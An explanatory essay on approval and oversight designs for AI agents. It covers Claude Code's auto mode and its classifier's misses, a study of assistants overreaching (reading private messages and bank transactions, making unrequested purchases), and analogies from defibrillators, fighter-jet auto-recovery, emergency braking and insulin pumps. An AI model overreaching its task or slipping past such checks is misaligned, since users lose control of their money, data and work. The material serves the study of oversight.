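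In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up some proposed changes without meaning it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warns against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling Claude to wait for a review before publishing anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode enforces these limits by rereading the conversation before each decision, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that set it. Summer Yue said she lost her instruction to OpenClaw this way. The documentation recommends a standing rule for anything the agent must never do.

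### When auto mode returns to the user

After a block, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. Approval requests resume after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Once the user approves the action, the session returns to auto mode. Users can also review recently blocked actions and approve one for Claude to retry. Those who always want to decide on a certain kind of action can write a standing rule that requires their approval, even in auto mode.

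In March 2026, auto mode was a research preview on Anthropic's Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between approving everything and skipping the checks. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. By November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic also began making it the default in most other Claude apps in late October. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which passes the final approval to a separate reviewing agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

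The feature now extends beyond Claude Code, but Anthropic notes that its August data are specifically about that product. Those results may not carry over, since a model can probably recognise a command that wipes a folder as dangerous more easily than an email that would offend an editor. Fixed limits provide some protection in the browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information into a page, whichever mode the user has chosen, and can't make purchases or permanently delete emails at all.

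### A day with 18 actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval on everyday tasks. In a simulation, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel arrangements. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, the day's tasks required 11, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the person's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

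One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. People in the third group first set four standing rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. OpenAI's dots let users write similar rules, but in this study each rule had to be "allow", "ask" or "never".

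| Design | Requests per person | Average time spent | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions passed to the person | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. The difference between them and people who approved every action was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between them and the automated-review group could be chance. The assistant completed nearly all the required actions in every group, so the better-protected groups weren't simply refusing more of everything.

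The automated reviewer's 53.9% result understates how well it did. It referred all seven overreaching actions to the person, along with three required ones, and people then approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking all ten would have stopped every case of overreach, but it would also have stopped the airport ride and two harmless deletions until someone intervened. Yan's experiment therefore provides little evidence about Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks first and asks later.

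### Why people's own rules protected them less

The standing rules seldom decided an action in advance. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 became approval requests, and people approved 133 of them.

They approved each kind of overreach more often than the other groups did:

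| Overreaching action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved after automated review | Approved after an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
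| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

If the rule-setters had approved those 199 requests at the same rates as people asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. So the rule-setters lost protection by approving requests, not through the rules themselves.

Yan's data don't show why people in this group said yes so often. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already done their checking. Or the most cautious people may have chosen "never", so that only the more willing ones saw the requests. That can't fully explain it, because 60% of the group's overreach went through even when the total includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

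Private information was the category where a firm rule would have worked best. Both actions in it were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would try later, so keeping the decision open must have seemed sensible. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions in total.

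Some people were probably glad the assistant overreached, and nearly everyone let it call the airport. But the rule-setters had also answered questions about similar actions beforehand, and they approved 24 of the 56 requests for something they had earlier said the assistant should never do. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or given in to a request that sounded helpful.

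People in all three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably. A questionnaire alone would not have shown that the designs differed in how well they protected users.

Yan ran the study alone. Yan randomly assigned participants to three groups, then recruited more people for only the standing-rules group because it was smaller. That group had only 16 people in the original random sample, but the gap between them and people who approved everything was similar, at 25 percentage points compared with 20 in the full sample. The simulation took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or data at risk. The four rules were also too broad to let people allow small purchases and forbid large ones, which may have led them to choose "ask" more often.

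### Fewer requests that people can judge

When asked about every action, Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that the professional testers stopped. The experiments are too different to compare strictly, but how they presented requests may account for much of the gap. Yan's participants read short, plain descriptions of each proposed action and made only 18 decisions. More than a third of the actions were overreach, and a person who has just refused one request has more reason to read the next. The testers had to spot one dangerous command among many routine ones.

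Plans have similar advantages. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but normally changes no files until the user approves it. The user can edit the plan, send it back with comments, or approve it and choose whether to approve each edit afterwards. The 39% suggests that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but it isn't a count of dangers avoided, because rejecting a plan often just means asking for a better one. People also see the plan before most of the work begins, when their choices can still shape the result.

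Approving a plan doesn't settle what happens if the agent later departs from it. The older side panel of Claude's browser extension addresses this with a plan that lists the websites Claude intends to use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work on those sites by itself, but it has to ask before visiting other sites or taking certain sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. For the Paris trip, the writer might approve the airline's site and one hotel site in a single request. The newer panel, which runs on Anthropic's Cowork product, has no such plan and uses auto mode by default.

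### Predicting what the user would allow

An assistant could also learn from past answers so that it asks for permission less often. Wu and colleagues asked roughly 200 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with which tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a "yes" or "no" for that occasion only.

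The researchers then combined two ways of predicting each person's answers. A language model considered the person's earlier decisions and details such as age group and attitude to privacy. A second program based its predictions on people who had made similar decisions, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers enjoyed. The language model also took this program's most confident predictions into account.

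The combined system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it used only its highest-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

A program that always said yes would have scored 69%, because people allowed sharing in 69% of the decisions in the test. With no record of a person's past choices, the system scored only 66.9%. Adding the person's answers on one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%. Its scores also varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the most predictable fifth and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth.

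The test used only "always" and "never" answers. It left out answers that applied to one occasion, which made up more than half of the total and probably included many of the hardest decisions. The study also covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show whether an assistant could predict which emails the writer would want to see before they are sent.

A system that predicts its user's choices will also copy their mistakes. When people wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system trained on the answers of Claude Code users, who approve 97% of requests, would learn to approve nearly everything. Even for people with firm preferences, the system from Wu and colleagues would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had said "never".

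Yan suggests letting the user confirm any pattern the assistant finds. After the writer approved several messages to the same editor, the assistant could propose a standing rule for that editor and keep asking about messages to anyone new. He would then make a narrow rule with real examples in front of him, which Yan's participants couldn't do when they set four broad rules at the start of the day.

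### From approving to monitoring

Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These figures predate auto mode.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

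The figures fit that account but don't prove it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval was also the default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they already wanted. And users who have switched approval off have to interrupt to stop a bad step that they could otherwise have refused. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean closer attention.

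Most interruptions weren't clearly about safety either. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give Claude missing technical information or correct it. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. This kind of monitoring helps people get the result they want, but the study didn't measure how much overreach it catches. It may also work better for software than for other jobs, because programmers can run code to see whether it works. If the writer's assistant sends a rude email, interrupting it afterward can't undo the email.

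An agent's pauses to ask questions may matter as much as the user's interruptions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic's February study describes such pauses as an important form of oversight. Auto mode, which followed in March, nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. Users get fewer interruptions but may lose a chance to correct a wrong guess before the agent acts on it.

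Anthropic concludes that regulators would be wrong to require human approval of every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits when they run with fewer interruptions. Its testers' results support this conclusion in long sessions full of technical commands. In Yan's results, approving every action blocked the most overreach of the three designs when the day was short and the requests were clear, which counts against applying the conclusion everywhere.

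### Acting with a way to undo

Some actions need no approval because the user can reverse them. In one mode, Claude Code edits files in the project folder without asking, so that the user can review all the changes together afterwards. This suits projects in version control, a system that keeps earlier copies of files. But Claude can also delete files in the folder in this mode, and version control can't restore a file it never stored.

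Yan proposes a short countdown before reversible actions. The assistant would act when the countdown ended unless the user stopped it, which is a form of management by exception, and the user could still undo the action later. Yan didn't test the idea, but it would spare the user a permission request each time the assistant filed an email.

### Comparing the five approaches

| Approach | When the person decides | Evidence of protection | Main weakness |
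|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Before every action | Blocked 60% of overreach in a short simulation, but only 14% of dangerous commands in coding sessions | People stop reading the requests or switch them off |
| Approve a plan | Before most of the work | Users reject 39% of plans, but it isn't clear how much harm this prevents | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Standing rules | In advance | Blocked 40% of overreach when most rules were "ask" | Broad rules are hard to commit to and can block useful actions |
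| Automated review | Only when the reviewer or a rule returns the decision | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands and 83% of 52 real cases of overreach | The reviewer may think the user has consented when he hasn't |
| Act with undo | Afterwards | None of these studies measured it | The person has to notice in time, and some actions can't be undone |

The percentages come from different tasks and cover different kinds of mistake, so they can't be used to rank the approaches. A designer can also combine them. Claude Code already uses standing rules together with automated review, and its users can approve a plan before it acts.

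The writer could set a standing rule against permanent deletion, approve a plan for the Paris trip, and let automated review handle the routine steps. The AI system would still ask for approval before making the payment or sending messages to editors.

The number of requests this would leave depends on the work. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would make 8 requests in 1,000 actions. But Claude itself judged which actions were irreversible, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. An assistant that mainly writes to clients would have to ask far more often.

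## When should a system be designed to decide without asking?

A user who can undo an action has less need to approve it first. But engineers have also let machines take irreversible actions, such as sending an electric shock through a patient's chest, because the person in charge often can't reply in time or can't tell which reply is right. Carmakers and insulin pump makers have followed the same reasoning, and some of it applies to an assistant that sorts email or spends money.

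### Defibrillators with and without a button

Bystanders can use an automated external defibrillator on someone in cardiac arrest. The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm. It advises a shock mainly for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of pumping. A semi-automatic model prompts the rescuer to press a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automatic one delivers it without a button press. St John, a New Zealand ambulance charity, explains that in both cases the device decides whether the patient needs a shock.

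An untrained rescuer can't check a defibrillator's decision to give a shock, but having the rescuer press the button gives people time to stand back, because anyone touching the patient could get a shock too.

Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, compared semiautomatic defibrillators, which require the user to press a button to give the shock, with automatic ones. They tested 236 new medical students using a manikin and a training device that gave no real shock. With no instruction, students who had to press the button were faster, averaging 77.5 seconds against 85.2 for those using the automatic model. The automatic model waited 3 seconds longer by design, which explains less than half of the gap. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, the averages were 55 seconds with the button and 59.6 with the automatic model.

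In that second round, three of the 118 students with the automatic model gave no shock. The voice prompts confused them, and they switched the device off while trying to press a shock button. People who expect a device to wait for their approval can accidentally stop one that acts on its own, so an automatic device has to make clear that they don't need to do anything more.

The button doesn't seem to protect bystanders much either. In *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation* (2008), Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues had untrained people treat a manikin while a bystander touched its arm. Rescuer and bystander were both clear of the manikin in 34% of cases with the automatic model and 18% with the semi-automatic one. The automatic model gave extra instructions, which may account for the difference. The researchers also excluded 26 of the 176 participants, which left uneven groups of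 68 and 82. Still, the results don't support the fear that automatic shocks are more dangerous to bystanders. Injuries appear to be rare, although many may go unreported. *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* (2009) found 29 published cases of harm to people other than the patient.

In real emergencies, relying on an operator to press the shock button can leave a patient without the shock. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 1,114 defibrillator recordings. The devices detected 99% of cases of pronounced ventricular fibrillation and correctly advised against a shock for 98% of the rhythms that don't call for one. They advised 1,091 shocks, 44 of them mistakenly. In 59 cases the patient didn't get the advised shock. The operator failed to deliver it in 33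 of these, someone removed the device in 17, and the operator pressed the off button in eight.

As a rough comparison, suppose that operators could recognise and stop all 44 mistaken shocks, and that the 33 patients whose operators failed to deliver a shock all needed one. Automatic devices would then deliver 33 more needed shocks and 44 more unneeded ones. They would still do more good unless the harm from an unneeded shock was at least three-quarters of the benefit from a needed one. In reality, operators can't recognise most mistaken advice, and only two of the shocks that followed it changed the heart's rhythm. This makes the case for automatic devices stronger, provided people don't switch them off.

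### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, preoccupied or unconscious. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths. A spoken warning can help a preoccupied pilot but not an unconscious one.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital terrain map. According to AFRL, it compares the aircraft's projected path with the ground and begins a recovery at the last instant. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, though Defence Blog notes there is an override.

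The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. If it took over during a deliberate low pass, pilots would have good reason to switch it off.

Waiting until the last instant also gives the system information that it would otherwise have to ask for. A steep dive high above the ground may be part of an attack, but a pilot with almost no time left to recover is very unlikely to be diving on purpose. In Horvitz's terms, the probability that the pilot wants the aircraft to pull up is then close to 1. The drawback is that a recovery won't work if it starts too late or relies on a wrong map.

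*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a video of one recovery, thought to be the system's fourth confirmed save. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system also saved a disoriented pilot over Alaska in 2020. AFRL credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while EurAsian Times counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. AFRL, which developed the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of the crashes it was built for. That figure is the developer's own estimate, but the saves happened, and in some of them nobody could have answered a request for permission.

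Pilots have mostly accepted the arrangement. Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of their research on the system, and published the results in 2017. The pilots generally trusted it, partly because they knew of lives it had saved, but they kept a healthy scepticism. The researchers also found that a display showing when the system was about to act could change how pilots flew. Pilots might use the display to fly closer to the limit, which would reduce the safety the system adds.

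### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in cars. Sensors track what is ahead, and the car usually warns the driver before it brakes. If the driver doesn't react or doesn't brake hard enough, the car brakes by itself.

Manufacturers sold some cars that only warned the driver of a collision ahead and others that also braked automatically, so researchers could compare the two. In a 2017 analysis of police-reported crashes, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found that cars with only the warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars with neither feature. Cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. People who choose to buy safety features may drive more carefully, but that would apply to both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them.

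The same analysis found that cars with both features were rear-ended 20% more often. A sudden stop can protect the people in front at some risk to those behind, who have no say in it.

Brakes that come on for no reason are a more obvious failure. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator expanded an investigation to about 3 million Hondas after drivers complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. A driver may need emergency braking only once in several years, so even a few false alarms can outnumber the times it helps. Designers therefore have the car wait until a collision is imminent, much as Auto GCAS does. UN rules on driver assistance treat a collision risk as imminent when avoiding it by braking would take at least 5 metres per second squared, about half the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road.

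### Who may start a lane change?

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. A car with such a system must have automatic emergency braking, which the system must not turn off while it is driving. The car can therefore brake in an emergency without asking, even though it may need the driver's permission to change lanes.

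The original regulation, which came into force in September 2024, distinguishes three kinds of manoeuvre:

| Kind of manoeuvre | What must happen first | If the driver doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it | Nothing happens |
| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes it and the driver agrees | Nothing happens |
| System-initiated | The system gives the driver enough notice to react | The car carries it out |

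The middle row is management by consent and the last is management by exception. Under the rules for confirmed manoeuvres, the system may propose a lane change only for a good reason, and after the driver agrees, it must check that the reason still exists and the path is clear before it moves. Designers of AI agents could copy this check. If the freelance writer approves a fare at noon and the price has doubled by the time the agent reaches the payment page, his approval should no longer count.

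For system-initiated manoeuvres, the original text calls for at least three seconds' notice where possible. A car at 130 km/h covers about 108 metres in that time. The driver can always override the system by steering, and the force needed may not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. But the original text left most of the specific requirements for these manoeuvres blank, marked "reserved".

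Regulators have since introduced provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for leaving out some requests to hold the wheel, in a first series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). GlobalAutoRegs also records that countries voted 41 to 0 for a supplement that deleted references to system-initiated manoeuvres, in case people misread them. The supplement presumably applies to the original version of the regulation, since the amended one is meant to allow such manoeuvres.

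GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists the adoption of a second series of amendments, which extends what driver-assistance systems may do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway's representative had objected that the wider scope for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative had asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the changes replied that each series added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems, which explains why the rules keep changing but not whether such evidence exists.

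In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz won the first German approval for assisted driving along a whole route, including city streets. The system handles lane changes, merging and turns at junctions, and the driver remains responsible (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets*, Mercedes says it could offer the system in other countries that adopt the new UN rules, which are due to take effect in January 2027. EU countries may vote on approving Tesla's supervised system on 15 December (European Transport Safety Council, 2026, *Q&A*).

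Management by exception depends on the driver paying attention, so the regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Under the original text, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds and escalate the warning within another three. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a safe stop within a further ten seconds. A driver could therefore look away for up to 18 seconds before the car begins to stop, and at 130 km/h it would travel 650 metres in that time. UNECE acknowledges that cameras can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road, and that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it improves.

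### Pilots who approved what they hadn't understood

If management by exception is risky when people stop paying attention, management by consent might seem safer. Airline pilots preferred consent in a survey that William Olson and Nadine Sarter published in 2000.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Olson and Sarter then tested how well consent worked. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents and respond to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the goals in the instruction were incompatible, or the automated systems carried out a sound instruction in the wrong way.

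The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were worst at spotting problems in how the automation carried out an instruction, particularly when it did more than they expected. A pilot who agrees to a lower altitude, for instance, may not think to check whether the computer has also changed the speed.

These were trained professionals who knew the task. Olson and Sarter attribute their mistakes to poor feedback from the system and to the difficulty of predicting what it would do. An approval request should therefore list everything that will change, including side effects the user didn't ask for. If rescheduling the writer's interview would also cancel his train booking, the assistant should include the cancellation in its request.

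The experiment isn't a reason to let the flight computer act alone, because the computer caused the problem in many of the scenarios, and even an unreliable check on it is better than none. But giving people only a veto also causes difficulties. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers had to either step in early, with little evidence that anything was wrong, or wait for evidence and have little time left to act. Auto GCAS avoids this dilemma by having the machine step in while the person normally stays in control.

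### Insulin

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An automated system links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and software adjusts the dose every few minutes. One adjustment every five minutes adds up to 288 decisions a day, many of them while the user is asleep. Users couldn't approve each one, and they have already agreed to the goal of keeping their blood sugar in a safe range.

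Most automated insulin delivery systems still need the user to announce meals and estimate the carbohydrate in them. Insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly, so a dose given after the sensor detects a meal is already late. These hybrid systems make the routine decisions themselves and ask the user only for the meal information they can't detect in time.

Sue Brown and colleagues tested a hybrid system in a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 2019. People using the system went from spending 61% of their time in the target blood sugar range to 71%, while those who controlled their own doses with the help of a sensor stayed at 59%. The difference is more than two hours a day.

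Later trials required less input from users. Goran Petrovski and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of announcing meals among 34 adolescents using the same hybrid system. Those who counted carbohydrates precisely spent 80% of the time in the target glucose range, and those who chose from preset amounts spent 74%. This is unusually direct evidence of what users lose by answering less precisely. The loss is real, but some teenagers would accept it to avoid counting carbohydrates.

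The "bionic pancreas" asks its users only whether a meal is larger than, smaller than or about the same as usual. A group of American hospitals tested it in a 13-week trial published in 2022. Users' average glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, while the comparison group's stayed at 7.7%. Severe low blood sugar was somewhat more frequent among users of the device, though the difference could be chance.

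A fully closed-loop system doses insulin without asking the user about meals. Charlotte Boughton and colleagues tested one in 2023 on 26 adults with type 2 diabetes, who spent eight weeks with the system and eight with their usual insulin treatment. Their glucose was in the target range 66% of the time with the closed loop and 32% without it. The gain was larger than in the hybrid trial, but these people started with much poorer glucose control, and people with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin. The result therefore doesn't show that someone with type 1 could stop announcing meals without their glucose control getting worse.

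The system can also act on bad information. If a sensor reads too high, the pump may deliver insulin that the body doesn't need, and nobody can take it back out. Systems therefore limit doses, reduce or suspend insulin when they predict low blood sugar, and sound an alarm when the sensor fails. They have the most freedom to give less insulin, because over a short period too little is usually safer than too much.

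### An AI that chooses which cases people see

In all these examples the person is short of time, asleep or unable to judge. Patrick Hemmer and colleagues (2023) tested a task without urgency, in which 196 people classified images. An AI system decided which images to classify itself and which to pass to the person.

People performed better and were more satisfied with the task when the AI divided the work this way. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI, notes that this held whether or not they knew the AI was delegating to them. Hemmer and colleagues traced both improvements to self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do the task. People who get images they can classify presumably feel more capable than people who get ones they can't.

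This need not contradict the evidence that people like to keep decisions, because the AI took away one that few people would miss. Participants still chose the label for every image they received. They were also classifying pictures for an experiment, and might object if an AI took over the most interesting parts of their own jobs.

An AI may also be better than people at dividing the work between them. In a related experiment published in 2022, Andreas Fügener and colleagues found that people and an AI together did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which images to hand over, but not when the people chose. People were poor at recognising which images they would get wrong, so asking them to approve each handover would have added little.

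A larger test came from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported a trial with about 80,000 women. In one group, an AI scored each scan, then one radiologist read the low-scoring scans and two read the highest-scoring ones. Radiologists in this group did 44% fewer readings and found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the group with standard double reading. The AI also marked suspicious areas on high-scoring scans, so the extra cancers may not be due to how the work was divided.

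In that trial a radiologist still read every scan, so a patient whom the AI scored wrongly missed only the second opinion. The AI had more authority in the image experiment, because nobody checked the images it kept. A designer who wants to test such a system on real work could begin with the Swedish arrangement.

### Conditions for deciding without asking

One feature the successful systems share is that asking would fail or defeat the purpose. For example, the pilot is unconscious, the rescuer can't read a heart rhythm, or the user would have to answer 288 times a day. Inconvenience alone is a weaker reason to act without asking, since a designer can often reduce it by having the system ask fewer or better questions.

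They also serve a narrow goal that the user already accepts. Pilots don't want to hit the ground, and people with diabetes choose their target range with their doctors. The system decides only how and when to serve that goal. A lane change fits less well, because drivers may differ on whether to overtake a lorry or stay behind it.

Before a system decides without asking, someone should also have measured how reliable it is on the kind of task it will face. Laboratory accuracy isn't enough. The Amsterdam researchers studied how defibrillators performed in real cardiac arrests, and in China, the question about lane changes was whether anyone had done the equivalent for cars.

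A system can catch nearly every emergency and still intervene far too often when nothing is wrong, so designers need to count false activations separately. The unwanted action does harm, and so does the annoyance that leads users to turn the system off and lose its protection. Auto GCAS and emergency braking limit false activations by waiting to intervene, but a fully closed insulin loop can't wait because it is already late when a meal begins.

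Finally, most of these systems have an override, but how much it protects people depends on whether they can use it. A driver watching the road can turn the wheel, but an unconscious pilot can't, and three students turned off a defibrillator when they meant to help. An override protects well against an occasional false activation, but it can't make an unreliable system safe for someone who isn't watching.

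No system meets every condition perfectly, and the image experiment, for example, involved no urgency. The narrow goal and the measured reliability seem the most necessary. Urgency doesn't make up for lacking either one, because nobody can then tell whether the system's decisions are good.

### A spam filter and an agent with a payment card

A spam filter sorts the writer's email all day without asking him. An agent with his card could spend his money the same way. The table compares the filter with two purchases, one of which is much easier to delegate to an agent than the other.

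| Condition | Spam filter | Agent reorders the same printer ink | Agent buys a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking would fail or defeat the purpose | Yes | Partly, as he may be busy when the ink runs out | Usually not |
| Narrow goal he accepts | Yes | Yes, with a fixed product and a maximum price | No, because price, time and comfort conflict |
| Measured reliability | Yes, from large numbers of past messages | Possible after enough correct orders | Hard to establish from a few trips |
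| Few false activations | Essential, since a real message may go missing | Likely if the agent can check the ink level | Unknown |
| Override | He can retrieve messages from the spam folder | He can return an unopened cartridge | Often expensive or impossible |

A spam filter should decide without asking, even though its decisions aren't urgent. Answering "Is this spam?" takes a person about as long as glancing at the message and deleting it, so a filter that asked would save almost no time. The filter should still avoid deleting messages permanently. If an editor's offer of work lands in the spam folder, the writer can recover it only if he looks there before the offer expires.

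Buying ink passes if he has set the product, the price and how often the agent may order. Buying a flight fails on nearly every row. An offer that expires in ten minutes would make asking harder, but it wouldn't show whether he would rather save $120 or sleep until eight. The seller may also have invented the deadline. If the agent skips approval whenever time is short, dishonest sellers can easily use false deadlines to get purchases made without the user's consent.

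The agent could have more freedom to stop a payment than to make one. Banks block suspicious card payments without asking, then let the customer confirm that they were genuine. If the agent notices that a client's bank details have changed or an invoice has arrived twice, it could hold the payment and tell the writer. Holding a payment is usually easier to reverse than sending one, though a hold can do damage, for example by making him late with his rent.

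### Decisions that the law keeps for people

The law may prevent even a reliable system from deciding alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

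As adopted in 2016, the article has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human review, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

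The Article 22 right belongs to the person the decision affects, who may not be the one using the AI. Decisions about printer ink or spam would rarely come under it. But suppose a magazine used an agent to choose which freelancers to drop, with no editor involved. Even if the editor were glad to avoid the requests and the agent chose well, the freelancers could still object, because they never agreed to let a machine decide whether they kept their income.

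A company can't avoid the article just by having a person click "confirm". Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities says that human review must be meaningful and done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An editor who approved an agent's choices without reading them would give the magazine a weak defence and do little to help the freelancers.
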